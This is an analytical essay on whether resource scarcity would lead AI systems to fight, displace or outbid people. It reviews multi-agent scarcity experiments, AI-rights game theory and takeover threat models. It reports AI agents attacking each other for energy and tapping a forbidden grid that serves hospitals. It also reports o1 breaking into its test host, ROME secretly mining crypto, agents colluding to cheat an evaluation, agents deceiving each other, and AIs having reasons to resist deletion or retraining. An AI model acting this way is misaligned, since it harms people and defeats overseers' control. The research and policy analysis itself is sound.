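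Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire worth $170 billion, for $77. The $77 is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault can afford to give it away, but he would part with it only for something he wanted. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade for the sunlight, because an AI might get whatever they offered for less elsewhere. Even a small share of the Sun's light is useful, so an AI that always wants more energy and cares nothing for people would take it.

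This argument is about opportunity cost, which is easily confused with shortage. A shortage means there is too little to meet everyone's needs. An opportunity cost is what an agent gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. The AI Yudkowsky describes could keep everyone alive and lose almost nothing. But sparing Earth would still mean giving up something, however small, and an agent that puts no value on Earth has no reason to give that up. Building more power stations can end a shortage, but it can't reduce an opportunity cost to zero.

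He also argues that some AI would want that much energy even if others settled for less. He says a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would treat it as a failure and build another, because systems that work relentlessly on hard problems make more money. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a computer during a security test in 2024. A fault kept the target from starting, so o1 found a way into the system that ran the test and started a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but o1's task was complete once it had the answer, so a persistent system doesn't necessarily have a goal without a limit.

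### A slight concern for people

If sparing Earth takes so little energy, even slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to do it. An AI willing to give up one billionth of its energy to keep people alive would leave the gap in the shell, since the gap lets through less than half that much.

Yudkowsky answers that people would then be protected by the AI's concern for them, not by the size of the Solar System. If developers could make an AI care about people, he says, they wouldn't need a large Solar System, because 800 GW would keep every human body running. That is only partly right. The size does matter, because an AI that cared too little about people to give up a large share of its resources for them could still give up a tiny one.

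He also points out that Arnault could spend $77 at a time at random until he was bankrupt and still miss almost everything he could have bought. By the same reasoning, an AI with a few random concerns would be unlikely to care about people. But people would not be a random choice for an AI that learned from human writing and whose developers tried to make it care about them. It might still care in a way that people would hate, for example by keeping a few of them alive as specimens.

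A commenter on the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping Earth habitable would also slow the AI's expansion by perhaps a month, which is about one part in 120 billion for an AI that planned to use its resources for 10 billion years. The delay would matter more to an AI that feared a rival, since a month might decide which of them got everything.

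### Expanding elsewhere

An AI might also need fewer resources to expand into space than to fight people for what they have. Nobody defends the asteroids, and solar panels in orbit need no farmland. But expanding into space could still harm people. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so an expanding AI would have good reason to use it first. Earth would freeze if the AI blocked the Sun's light, even without any fight over resources on Earth.

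*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests that an AI might prefer to live off what people produce. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a bandit who stays in one place has a reason to limit his theft. If villagers produce 100 a year, he can take everything once and leave them to starve, or take 40 every year and have more by the third year. The same incentive could restrain a very powerful AI, but only while people produced more for it than it could produce with the same land and energy.

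The cost of sparing people would also depend on how much the AI could already reach.

| Energy the AI can reach | Share it gives up by leaving people what they use now |
|---|---|
| Today's energy supply | Almost all |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | At least a tenth, for farmland and pasture |
| The Sun's whole output | One part in 2.2 billion, for all of Earth's sunlight |

An AI limited to today's energy supply would face a real shortage, and if it cared about people only enough to spare them a billionth of its energy, that wouldn't protect anyone. But it would probably still rely on people to repair the grid and make its chips, so it could lose more by attacking people than by building new power stations. The danger to people may be greatest if an AI stops needing them before it can get much of its energy from beyond Earth.

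## How AI agents behave when resources run short

Researchers have tested how AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own actions, behave in small artificial shortages. Most of the tests are games in which the agents need fish, fruit or energy to keep going. These tests are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether shortage makes AI systems more aggressive, and some also test whether rules and communication help.

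### Learning to fight over apples

The best-known early test came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected, and each apple grew back in the same place after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no points, so the only reason to do it was to collect apples without competition.

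The agents learned the game from scratch by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired at each other more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, an agent gained nothing by removing the other, and the agents did not learn to fight.

Shortage can therefore produce aggression even in agents that have no instincts and weren't trained on human writing. But the game leaves out most of what prevents war in the bargaining model. The agents couldn't talk, trade or agree to split the apples, and fighting destroyed nothing.

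In the apple-picking game Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fought more, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two agents playing wolves got a larger reward for catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability made the agents better at whatever behavior was rewarded, so Gathering is poor evidence that more capable AI is more aggressive in general.

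### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models, which learn from human writing and can talk to each other, can share a resource without using it up. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of the same model share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture, and each privately decides how much to take every month. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the resource is lost for good if it falls below five units. All but the most powerful models used it up, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

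*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to think through the long-term consequences of taking too much. The agents caused the shortage rather than reacting to one, and the failures did not involve fighting.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a similar fishery. Five agents each needed seven fish a round for 12 rounds, or 35 a round in total. The remaining fish doubled before the next round, up to the lake's capacity of 100, so a full lake could supply 50 fish a round indefinitely.

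Rehm also let some groups make laws, which the agents wrote as short computer programs. A checker tested each law, the agents voted, and the game enforced any law that won a majority. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each percentage in the table comes from 40 runs. A group "survived" if it reached the last round and nobody starved.

| Lake's final capacity | Catch it can sustain | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
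|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 56 | 28 | 0 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

Almost half the groups without laws failed even when fish were plentiful. Laws seem to have helped in that case, although the improvement is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

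In the smallest lake, someone had to leave or starve unless the group had saved enough beforehand. The agents often proposed expelling members but voted against it. Across all three lakes, 16.9 per cent of proposed laws had a preview that named a victim, and only 1.6 per cent of those laws passed. A group that expelled someone early could still count as surviving, so voting against expulsion caused many groups to fail to survive.

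Rehm then tested a single expulsion law, varying only when it took effect and what the voters saw. The voters approved it 8.3 per cent of the time if the preview named the victim, and 54.7 per cent of the time if the expulsion came later and the ballot named nobody. In the second case, most voters mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so they had probably understood the law.

In this game there was too little for everyone to survive, which is when the bargaining model predicts fighting is most likely. The agents usually let the whole group starve. But they had no way to attack each other, so the game doesn't show whether they would have.

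### What helped the groups survive

A reserve of 100 units in the group's treasury raised group survival in the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The agents still had to pass a law to share it out, and ten of the 11 surviving groups kept all five members. Because the reserve also reduced the shortage, this result doesn't isolate the effect of rules. Allowing the agents to reason at greater length also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but all 11 surviving groups had expelled someone. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, survival was 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

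Other researchers have varied agents' power, norms and communication. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* found that groups of equals kept the shared resource near its capacity, while groups with unequal power exhausted it earlier and more often. That fits Ostrom's evidence from irrigators of roughly similar strength. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the researchers told agents to be altruistic or selfish. With most models, groups in a harsh environment collapsed early whether they started out altruistic or selfish.

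Evidence is mixed on whether communication between agents reduces conflict. It reduced conflict by 22.5 points in a strategic game described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), communication and a memory of other agents' reputations could help more of the group survive, but often alongside more conflict. Agents in that study also deceived each other without explicit permission to lie.

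### Two agents and no food

In other games, agents can attack each other. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents search for food. An agent dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

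In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit a turn, so each could last about 20 turns, and killing the other could at most double that. The researchers repeated the test after telling the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
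|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Each of five other models | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five models that never attacked, gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of standard trials. Under the same extreme shortage, some models killed, some shared and some did neither.

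All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the other. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, a difference that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when they called the situation a game. Another of their tests weakens the case for a general instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a deadly patch of poison. GPT-4o usually refused to cross, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour to stay alive in half the earlier trials, followed the instruction every time. Gemini seems to have been responding to the situation that each prompt described, not to a fixed desire to live.

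Agents in larger simulations with plenty of food mostly gathered it, reproduced and shared, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked occasionally. Because these simulations also differed in size and length, with up to 60 agents and as many as 1,000 turns, the results can't show how quickly attacks increase as food runs out.

### Taking power from people

The argument about AI and scarcity concerns people losing resources, and one experiment tests something close to that. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) had four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, with each copy using one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden electricity grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it would harm people.

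The experiment used three levels of supply. At the lowest, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two, the agents started with enough power to survive without taking anything. Over 570 runs, five of the 11 models changed how often they broke the rule depending on supply, while the other six showed no significant change.

Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid on an average of 19.7 out of 52 possible turns per run when power was most plentiful, and on 31.3 when it was scarcest. Shortage therefore accounts for a little over a third of its violations in the harshest setting, and it would have committed the rest even without needing the power. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, however much power it had. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the amount of power available.

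*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a simulated market. When agents were low on stock, their odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a false statement, were 1.58 times as high as at other times. If 10 in 100 messages were misaligned at other times, about 15 in 100 would be misaligned when stock was low. But an AI judge labelled the messages, and with other judges the ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36 and could have been due to chance.

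### More aggression in times of plenty

*TerraLingua* (2026) found the opposite pattern among agents that lived on a grid, gathered energy, had offspring and left notes for others. Aggression was rare overall, but groups showed the most aggression, territorial conflict and punishment when food was plentiful. One agent reported taking 20 units of energy from another to assert its dominance in the area.

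The agents with plentiful food also had longer memories than most of the others, which might have made them more aggressive. But another group with equally long memories and little food was less aggressive, so memory alone can't explain the result. The researchers think agents whose survival was not at risk were freer to defend territory. Agents with more energy may also have been more worth robbing, as African farmers are after a good harvest. The experiment used one model and five runs per condition, and another AI labelled the behaviour, so the result is better treated as a counterexample than as a general rule.

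Access to each other's notes also seems to have affected how agents behaved. When food was scarce and agents couldn't read each other's notes, individual aggression was the highest of any condition, and altruism fell. Agents often used their notes to share plans and record where food was, much as people use public records to manage a common resource.

### Incidents outside games

In late 2025, researchers reported that an AI agent, ROME, had used some of the chips meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency (*Let It Flow*, technical report, 2025). Nobody had told it to, and its tasks didn't require it. The researchers call such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of the training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) identifies them as a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

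This is power-seeking even on the narrow definition, because the agent took more than its task needed. But it doesn't look like a response to scarcity, since the report describes no shortage the agent was trying to relieve and nothing it wanted to buy. Training by trial and error may simply have led it to try an action that happened to be available.

In a larger incident in July 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation was scored, so that they could cheat.

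The agents were short of information, but an agent can share information without losing it. They cooperated on a large scale, and some ended their own runs early to help the others. A few wanted access to other people's computers or accounts, which fits the theory that resources are useful for many goals. But the incident offers little support for the idea that shortage sets agents against each other.

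Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic told several agents to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents were fighting, because they had concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them on purpose. The conflict came from incompatible instructions and a misreading of the other agents' intentions, and more computing power would not have made the instructions compatible.

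### Role-play and weak controls

In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this work relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a strong theory and credited the apes with human traits. They see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that people don't want. Their criticism also applies to much research on AI and survival.

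Language models are trained on many stories about desperate characters. If a prompt describes a starving agent that can kill its neighbour for food, an attack may be only the model's prediction of how such a story continues. Masumori and Ikegami listed killing among the available actions. They got similar results with milder wording, but they still explicitly invited the agents to attack.

Some prompts also tell the agents to try to survive. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an agent attacked one of its own kind after the researchers had told it to care about its own survival and reproduction. The blogger snats told GPT-5.6 agents to live as long as possible on a limited shared budget, and reported a tragedy of the commons in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Neither result can show that the agents would have wanted to survive without being told to.

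Rehm found that in the most severe shortage, agents voted for their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 91 per cent with a reminder of their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 per cent with an instruction to act in their own interest.

Defenders of these experiments can reply that real agents also act on prompts. A company might tell an agent to keep a service running whatever happens, and if the agent then cuts off a hospital's electricity, the patients are harmed whether or not it was playing a part. ROME also shows that training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody prompted.

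This sensitivity to a single sentence is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it also means that GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent reflects that prompt as much as the model. The figure is therefore little evidence of how the same model would run a power station. Prompts can also make agents safer. When Mohammadi and Yavari added moral instructions, Qwen's violations in the harshest setting fell from 31.3 to 20.8 per run. When the agent instead received a message describing guilt after it broke the rule, violations fell to 6.9.

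A better test would keep the agents, the wording and the available actions the same, change only the supply, and repeat the experiment many times. Gathering came close, but its agents couldn't negotiate. Future games should also give agents more ways to relieve a shortage. A company that runs short of electricity can buy more or build a power station, but in most of these games the agents could only share what there was, take it from someone else or go without.

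## War, displacement and purchase: three ways people could lose resources to AI

An agent in a simple game can usually get another agent's energy only by attacking it or asking for it. A capable AI system in the real world would have more options. It could fight people for land and electricity, use those resources without regard for anyone who depends on them, or buy them. Writers on AI risk have developed a threat model for each, and only the first resembles the wars that conflict researchers study.

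| Threat model | How people lose resources | AI's power | Does scarcity have to cause war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | The two sides fail to agree on a division and fight | Roughly equal to people's | Only in part, since other obstacles prevent a deal |
| Displacement | AI uses land, energy and materials that people need to live | Far greater than people's | No |
| Purchase | AI systems and their owners outbid people | Can be modest at first | No, though some resources must be scarce |

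### War between rough equals

Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what people will do, and that have roughly human-level power. These systems wouldn't need a country of their own to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. They could rebel inside a weak state or pool their resources through large companies. Goldstein thinks three obstacles to a deal between people and these systems would be unusually serious.

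People and AI could fail to reach a deal that avoids war because AI's strength is hard to measure. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI, and engineers can't reliably read its plans from its inner workings. Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure and settle for half each. But people and AI may draw different conclusions from the same data, and people who see AI as just a tool may feel certain of winning. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 units of resources and war would destroy a fifth of them. People who feel certain of winning expect 80 units from fighting. If the AI gives itself a 30 per cent chance, it expects 24. Together they would want at least 104 units, so no division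 of 100 can satisfy both.

Another obstacle is that AI's power may grow quickly. Developers improve models by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. People would therefore doubt that an AI would keep today's bargain once it was stronger. Goldstein draws on later work by Fearon, who found that rational rivals can usually adjust to a gradual shift in power but may fight over a sudden one. In the earlier river example, the declining side fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. People would thus have a reason to attack first if an AI's chance were about to jump from 20 to 60 per cent. If it instead rose by 10 points a year for four years, they would do better to keep making concessions.

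The peaceful version could still be bad for people. As the AI's chance of winning rises from 20 to 60 per cent, what it could expect from a war rises from 16 units to 48, so it will want a larger share in any deal. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI, partly to avoid sudden shifts. A cap that only slowed the growth of AI's power might prevent a war but not stop people from losing most of their resources.

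Some agreements between people and AI would themselves shift power from one side to the other. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and letting an AI improve itself without limit would weaken people. Disputes over off-switches and self-improvement are not about a scarce resource, so they would remain even if electricity were free.

The last of Goldstein's obstacles is a lack of focal points, which are solutions that people expect each other to choose because they stand out. If two strangers are offered a prize for writing down the same positive number, they will often both write 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that armies limit wars in a similar way, by stopping at a river or by not using gas. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that shows restraint while its enemy doesn't gets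 nothing, so restraint makes sense only if each side expects it from the other.

Such limits work best when both sides have the same things to lose. A government may spare enemy cities hoping to save its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating artificial focal points, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers. The lack of focal points better explains why a small war might become a total one than why it would start.

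Goldstein argues that people and AI could fight over scarce resources, but that the cause would be mistrust and misjudgement rather than the scarcity itself. His argument therefore needs evidence that the two sides would want some of the same things and would be bad at making deals, but it doesn't need shortages to make war likely. Human history is useful evidence here, although no past rival could copy itself or double its abilities within months.

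The bargaining model stops applying once AI is vastly stronger than people. This creates a tension in Goldstein's account, because if AI improves as fast as he fears, the period in which the two are roughly equal could be short.

### Displacement by a much stronger AI

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that AI systems smarter than people would develop goals of their own and easily win any conflict. But the deaths they predict don't require a conflict. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

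Suppose an AI wants to run more computers and covers a country's farmland with solar panels. The people who depended on the farms starve. The AI had no dispute with them and may already have had plenty of electricity, but the land was a cheap place to build. Only the people experience a shortage, and the AI's building caused it, so this is not a case of shortage leading rivals to fight.

Displacement still requires the other three premises in some form. The AI must keep seeking resources, it must take ones that people need, and people must be unable to stop it. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, leaving out the step from scarcity to war raises the chance that the whole argument holds from about 41 to about 51 per cent. Evidence that states rarely fight over rivers shouldn't lower that second figure.

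Such an event would barely appear in statistics on human wars, because most of the victims would starve without any fighting. The destruction of animal habitats is a closer comparison. Loggers who clear a forest for palm oil aren't at war with the orangutans that live there, and the orangutans' need for the trees has little effect on how many the loggers cut. But people have also set aside national parks for animals that give them little in return. An AI that controlled the Sun's output would give up very little by sparing Earth's sunlight, so whether it did would depend on whether it cared about people at all.

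*Resources for Chapter 5*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI wouldn't keep them for their usefulness. This seems plausible for an AI that is better than people at everything. The supplement's other central claim is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly, which is harder to support for an AI that has learned from human writing.

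Displacement may also be harder to separate from war than the orangutan comparison suggests. An AI that people could still stop would have to expect them to resist when it took the farmland. It might attack first to prevent that, or wait until they could no longer resist. If it attacked early, its reason would be the same fear of a rival's future actions that Goldstein describes.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about a selfish AI far stronger than people. He argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cares little about the future. If several AIs compete for what people produce, one that takes too much will lose those people to another. If there is only one AI and it is patient, it has reason to leave people enough to keep working,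 as a settled bandit does, so that it can keep taking a share of what they produce.

People might still have some leverage over an AI with no long-term stake in them, because it can't steal goods nobody has made yet. Until the AI paid them in advance, they could produce only what they needed to survive. Thompson takes this idea from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. All these protections assume that the AI wants what people produce. If it wants only the land under their homes, a threat to stop working gives it no reason to spare them.

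### What colonial history adds

The history of colonialism may be a better guide to displacement than wars between equals. In 1830 the United States had about 13 million people, fewer than eight per square mile. It wasn't short of land overall, but white settlers in Georgia wanted Cherokee territory for cotton and gold. The Cherokee had a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west anyway, and perhaps 4,000 died.

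Settlers' demand for land had been strong for generations, but the balance of power had changed. In the eighteenth century, Britain, France and Spain competed for Native American allies, which gave nations such as the Iroquois and the Creek bargaining power. After 1815, the United States had no comparable rival in the region. In 1994, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney suggested that settlers often bought land when they would have had to do the fighting themselves, and that fighting became more common once a standing army took on more of the burden. In both explanations, land stayed valuable while taking it became easier for the stronger side.

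There are several objections to applying this history to AI. European diseases killed a large share of Native Americans and weakened many communities before settlers took their land. Settlers also needed the same farmland as the people they displaced, whereas an AI might be able to build in deserts or in orbit. And Native Americans had no control over what settlers wanted, while AI developers can influence a system's goals and test it while it is still weak.

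Colonial rulers didn't always displace the people they conquered. In India, British officials mostly taxed the population instead of replacing it, because they profited from its work. This fits Thompson's argument that a strong ruler has a reason to keep productive subjects alive, but that reason doesn't ensure that they live well. For people facing a much stronger AI, much would therefore depend on whether their work was still worth anything.

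### Losing resources through the market

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose land, energy and political influence even if no AI system attacked them or plotted to gain power. Companies would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper, and those that refused would lose business to those that didn't. Workers' pay makes up around 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of it. In this account, the economy serves people largely because they supply its labour and spend their wages. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their influence over it.

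Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people might live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, people might become unable to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

People can lose access to a resource in this way while their incomes rise. Suppose a country has a fixed supply of 100 units of electricity, and everyone pays the same price for it.

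| | Households spend | AI companies spend | Price per unit | Households get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $60 billion | $40 billion | $1 billion | 60 units |
| Ten years later | $90 billion | $810 billion | $9 billion | 10 units |

Households spend 50% more than before but get only a sixth as much electricity. If the supply had grown to 600 units over the same decade, the price would have been $1.5 billion a unit and households would still have had 60 units. Building more power stations can therefore keep people from being priced out of electricity, at least while supply keeps up with demand, but it can't keep them from being priced out of land.

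Something similar may have happened in Bengal in 1943, when about 3 million people died in a famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was only slightly lower than usual. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers, who could no longer afford it. Other scholars think Sen underestimated the crop failure, so the case isn't a pure example of people starving because others outbid them. But it shows that a market can leave people without food even when nobody tries to take it from them.

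The purchase model assumes that some resources are scarce, since prices wouldn't rise otherwise, but it doesn't assume that scarcity causes violence. In this model people lose resources through peaceful purchases, so the fact that buyers rarely resort to force isn't reassuring, though it might seem so to someone who had read only the research on water wars.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar change in politics. Governments have a reason to provide schools and listen to voters because they depend on citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, much as some governments funded by oil revenue do. Voters in American towns could still reject data centres in November 2026, but on this argument such votes might matter less once governments had another source of income and labour.

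There are good reasons to doubt that this process would run to completion. People could own shares in AI companies, and governments could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures might keep people comfortable, but the measures would depend on political decisions that people had less and less power to influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, legislatures would have more time to change tax and property laws while citizens still had influence.

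### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists answer that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. A person or country has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than her accountant, Betty, but she would lose $500 of work. Betty charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is better at both jobs.

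The same reasoning can apply to an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose the AI can either find 100 prime numbers or repair ten computers in an hour, so it finds ten fewer primes for each computer it repairs. A person can find one prime or repair one computer in an hour. If the AI's only goal is to find primes, it gains by paying a person for each repair, as long as it could have found fewer than ten primes with the resources it pays. If the AI gets better at finding primes, the person's help becomes more valuable, because the AI would give up more primes by doing the repairs itself.

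The person may still be unable to live on what the AI pays. Suppose they need 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heat and shelter, and do five repairs a day. The AI could do the same repairs itself with 10 kilowatt-hours, so it would lose energy by paying the person more than that.

| What the AI is short of | Most it would pay for five repairs | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10 kilowatt-hours | 20 kilowatt-hours |
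| Chips | 40 kilowatt-hours | 20 kilowatt-hours |

If energy limits the AI, it won't pay a person more for repairs than the 10 kilowatt-hours it saves by not doing them itself. If chips are the limit, hiring the person frees chip time for other work, which the example assumes is worth 40 kilowatt-hours, so the AI can afford to pay a living wage. Salib and Goldstein make the same distinction, and warn that an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize it and "let humans starve in the dark."

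They add that a powerful AI might develop fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead of energy. That would help people for a while, but the AI could use the energy to make more chips. Today's shortages of AI equipment seem likely to last years rather than generations, so a wage that depends on a chip shortage might not last long either.

*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people with horses. After the car was invented, people still kept some horses for entertainment, but far fewer. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison in the MIRI essay on sunlight and points out that the usual arithmetic assumes workers go on existing whatever happens to their wages. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that if AI can do everything people do with fewer resources, it would make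 more economic sense to put the resources that keep people alive into more AI.

Unlike horses, people can own land and power stations. In the example above, someone who already has 20 kilowatt-hours a day would be glad to earn another 10, and the trade would make both sides richer. Someone with no property would need a job that paid enough to live on, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee. Whether people keep what they own therefore matters more than whether they can find work.

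*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI will trade with people if something already prevents it from taking what they have. Without that protection, the possibility of trade doesn't make their property any safer, because the AI could do more with the resources people use.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose protecting people by giving AI systems some legal rights. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns, and the police and courts will support the developer if the AI resists. An AI with goals its developer doesn't share therefore has a reason to disempower people before they stop it, and people who expect this have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with invented payoffs, where "attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

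| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. To make an AI obey instead of attacking, people would have to leave it with more than 1,000. If exploiting the AI brings 5,000 in total, they can do this and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, but they can't if it brings only 3,999. People also give something up every time they respect the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it.

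"AI Rights for Human Safety" favors giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, because these rights would make both people and AIs richer. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. No court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the winner would control the courts or leave nobody to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small contracts. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, each side gains 5,001 units after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

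Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just require more trades, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. In their example, if an AI values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to it, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. An AI that made thousands of trades a day and cared about the next decade could easily meet this condition, but one that expected people to cancel its rights next month could not.

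Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome after the change, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing an AI that people intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade makes human conflict less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in neither case could one group do all the other's work more cheaply, as AI might.

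### Would rights speed the loss of control?

One objection is that an AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed people. In response, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would attach duties to the rights those systems do receive. For instance, an AI might have to report how it uses computing power, and could lose property if it secretly increased its abilities. Salib and Goldstein also suggest preparing a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would lose more from an attack than people would.

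They argue that granting AIs rights would at worst delay a war, since in their model an AI of roughly human-level power will otherwise attack as soon as it can. This conclusion depends heavily on how likely war is without rights. Suppose people would lose such a war half the time, but would always lose a later war against an AI that had used its rights to grow stronger. If war is certain without rights, people face a 50 per cent chance of defeat, and rights that cut the risk of war to 40 per cent make them safer. If the risk of war without rights is only 20 per cent, the chance of defeat is 10 per cent, and rights would have to cut the risk of war below 10 per cent to make people safer.

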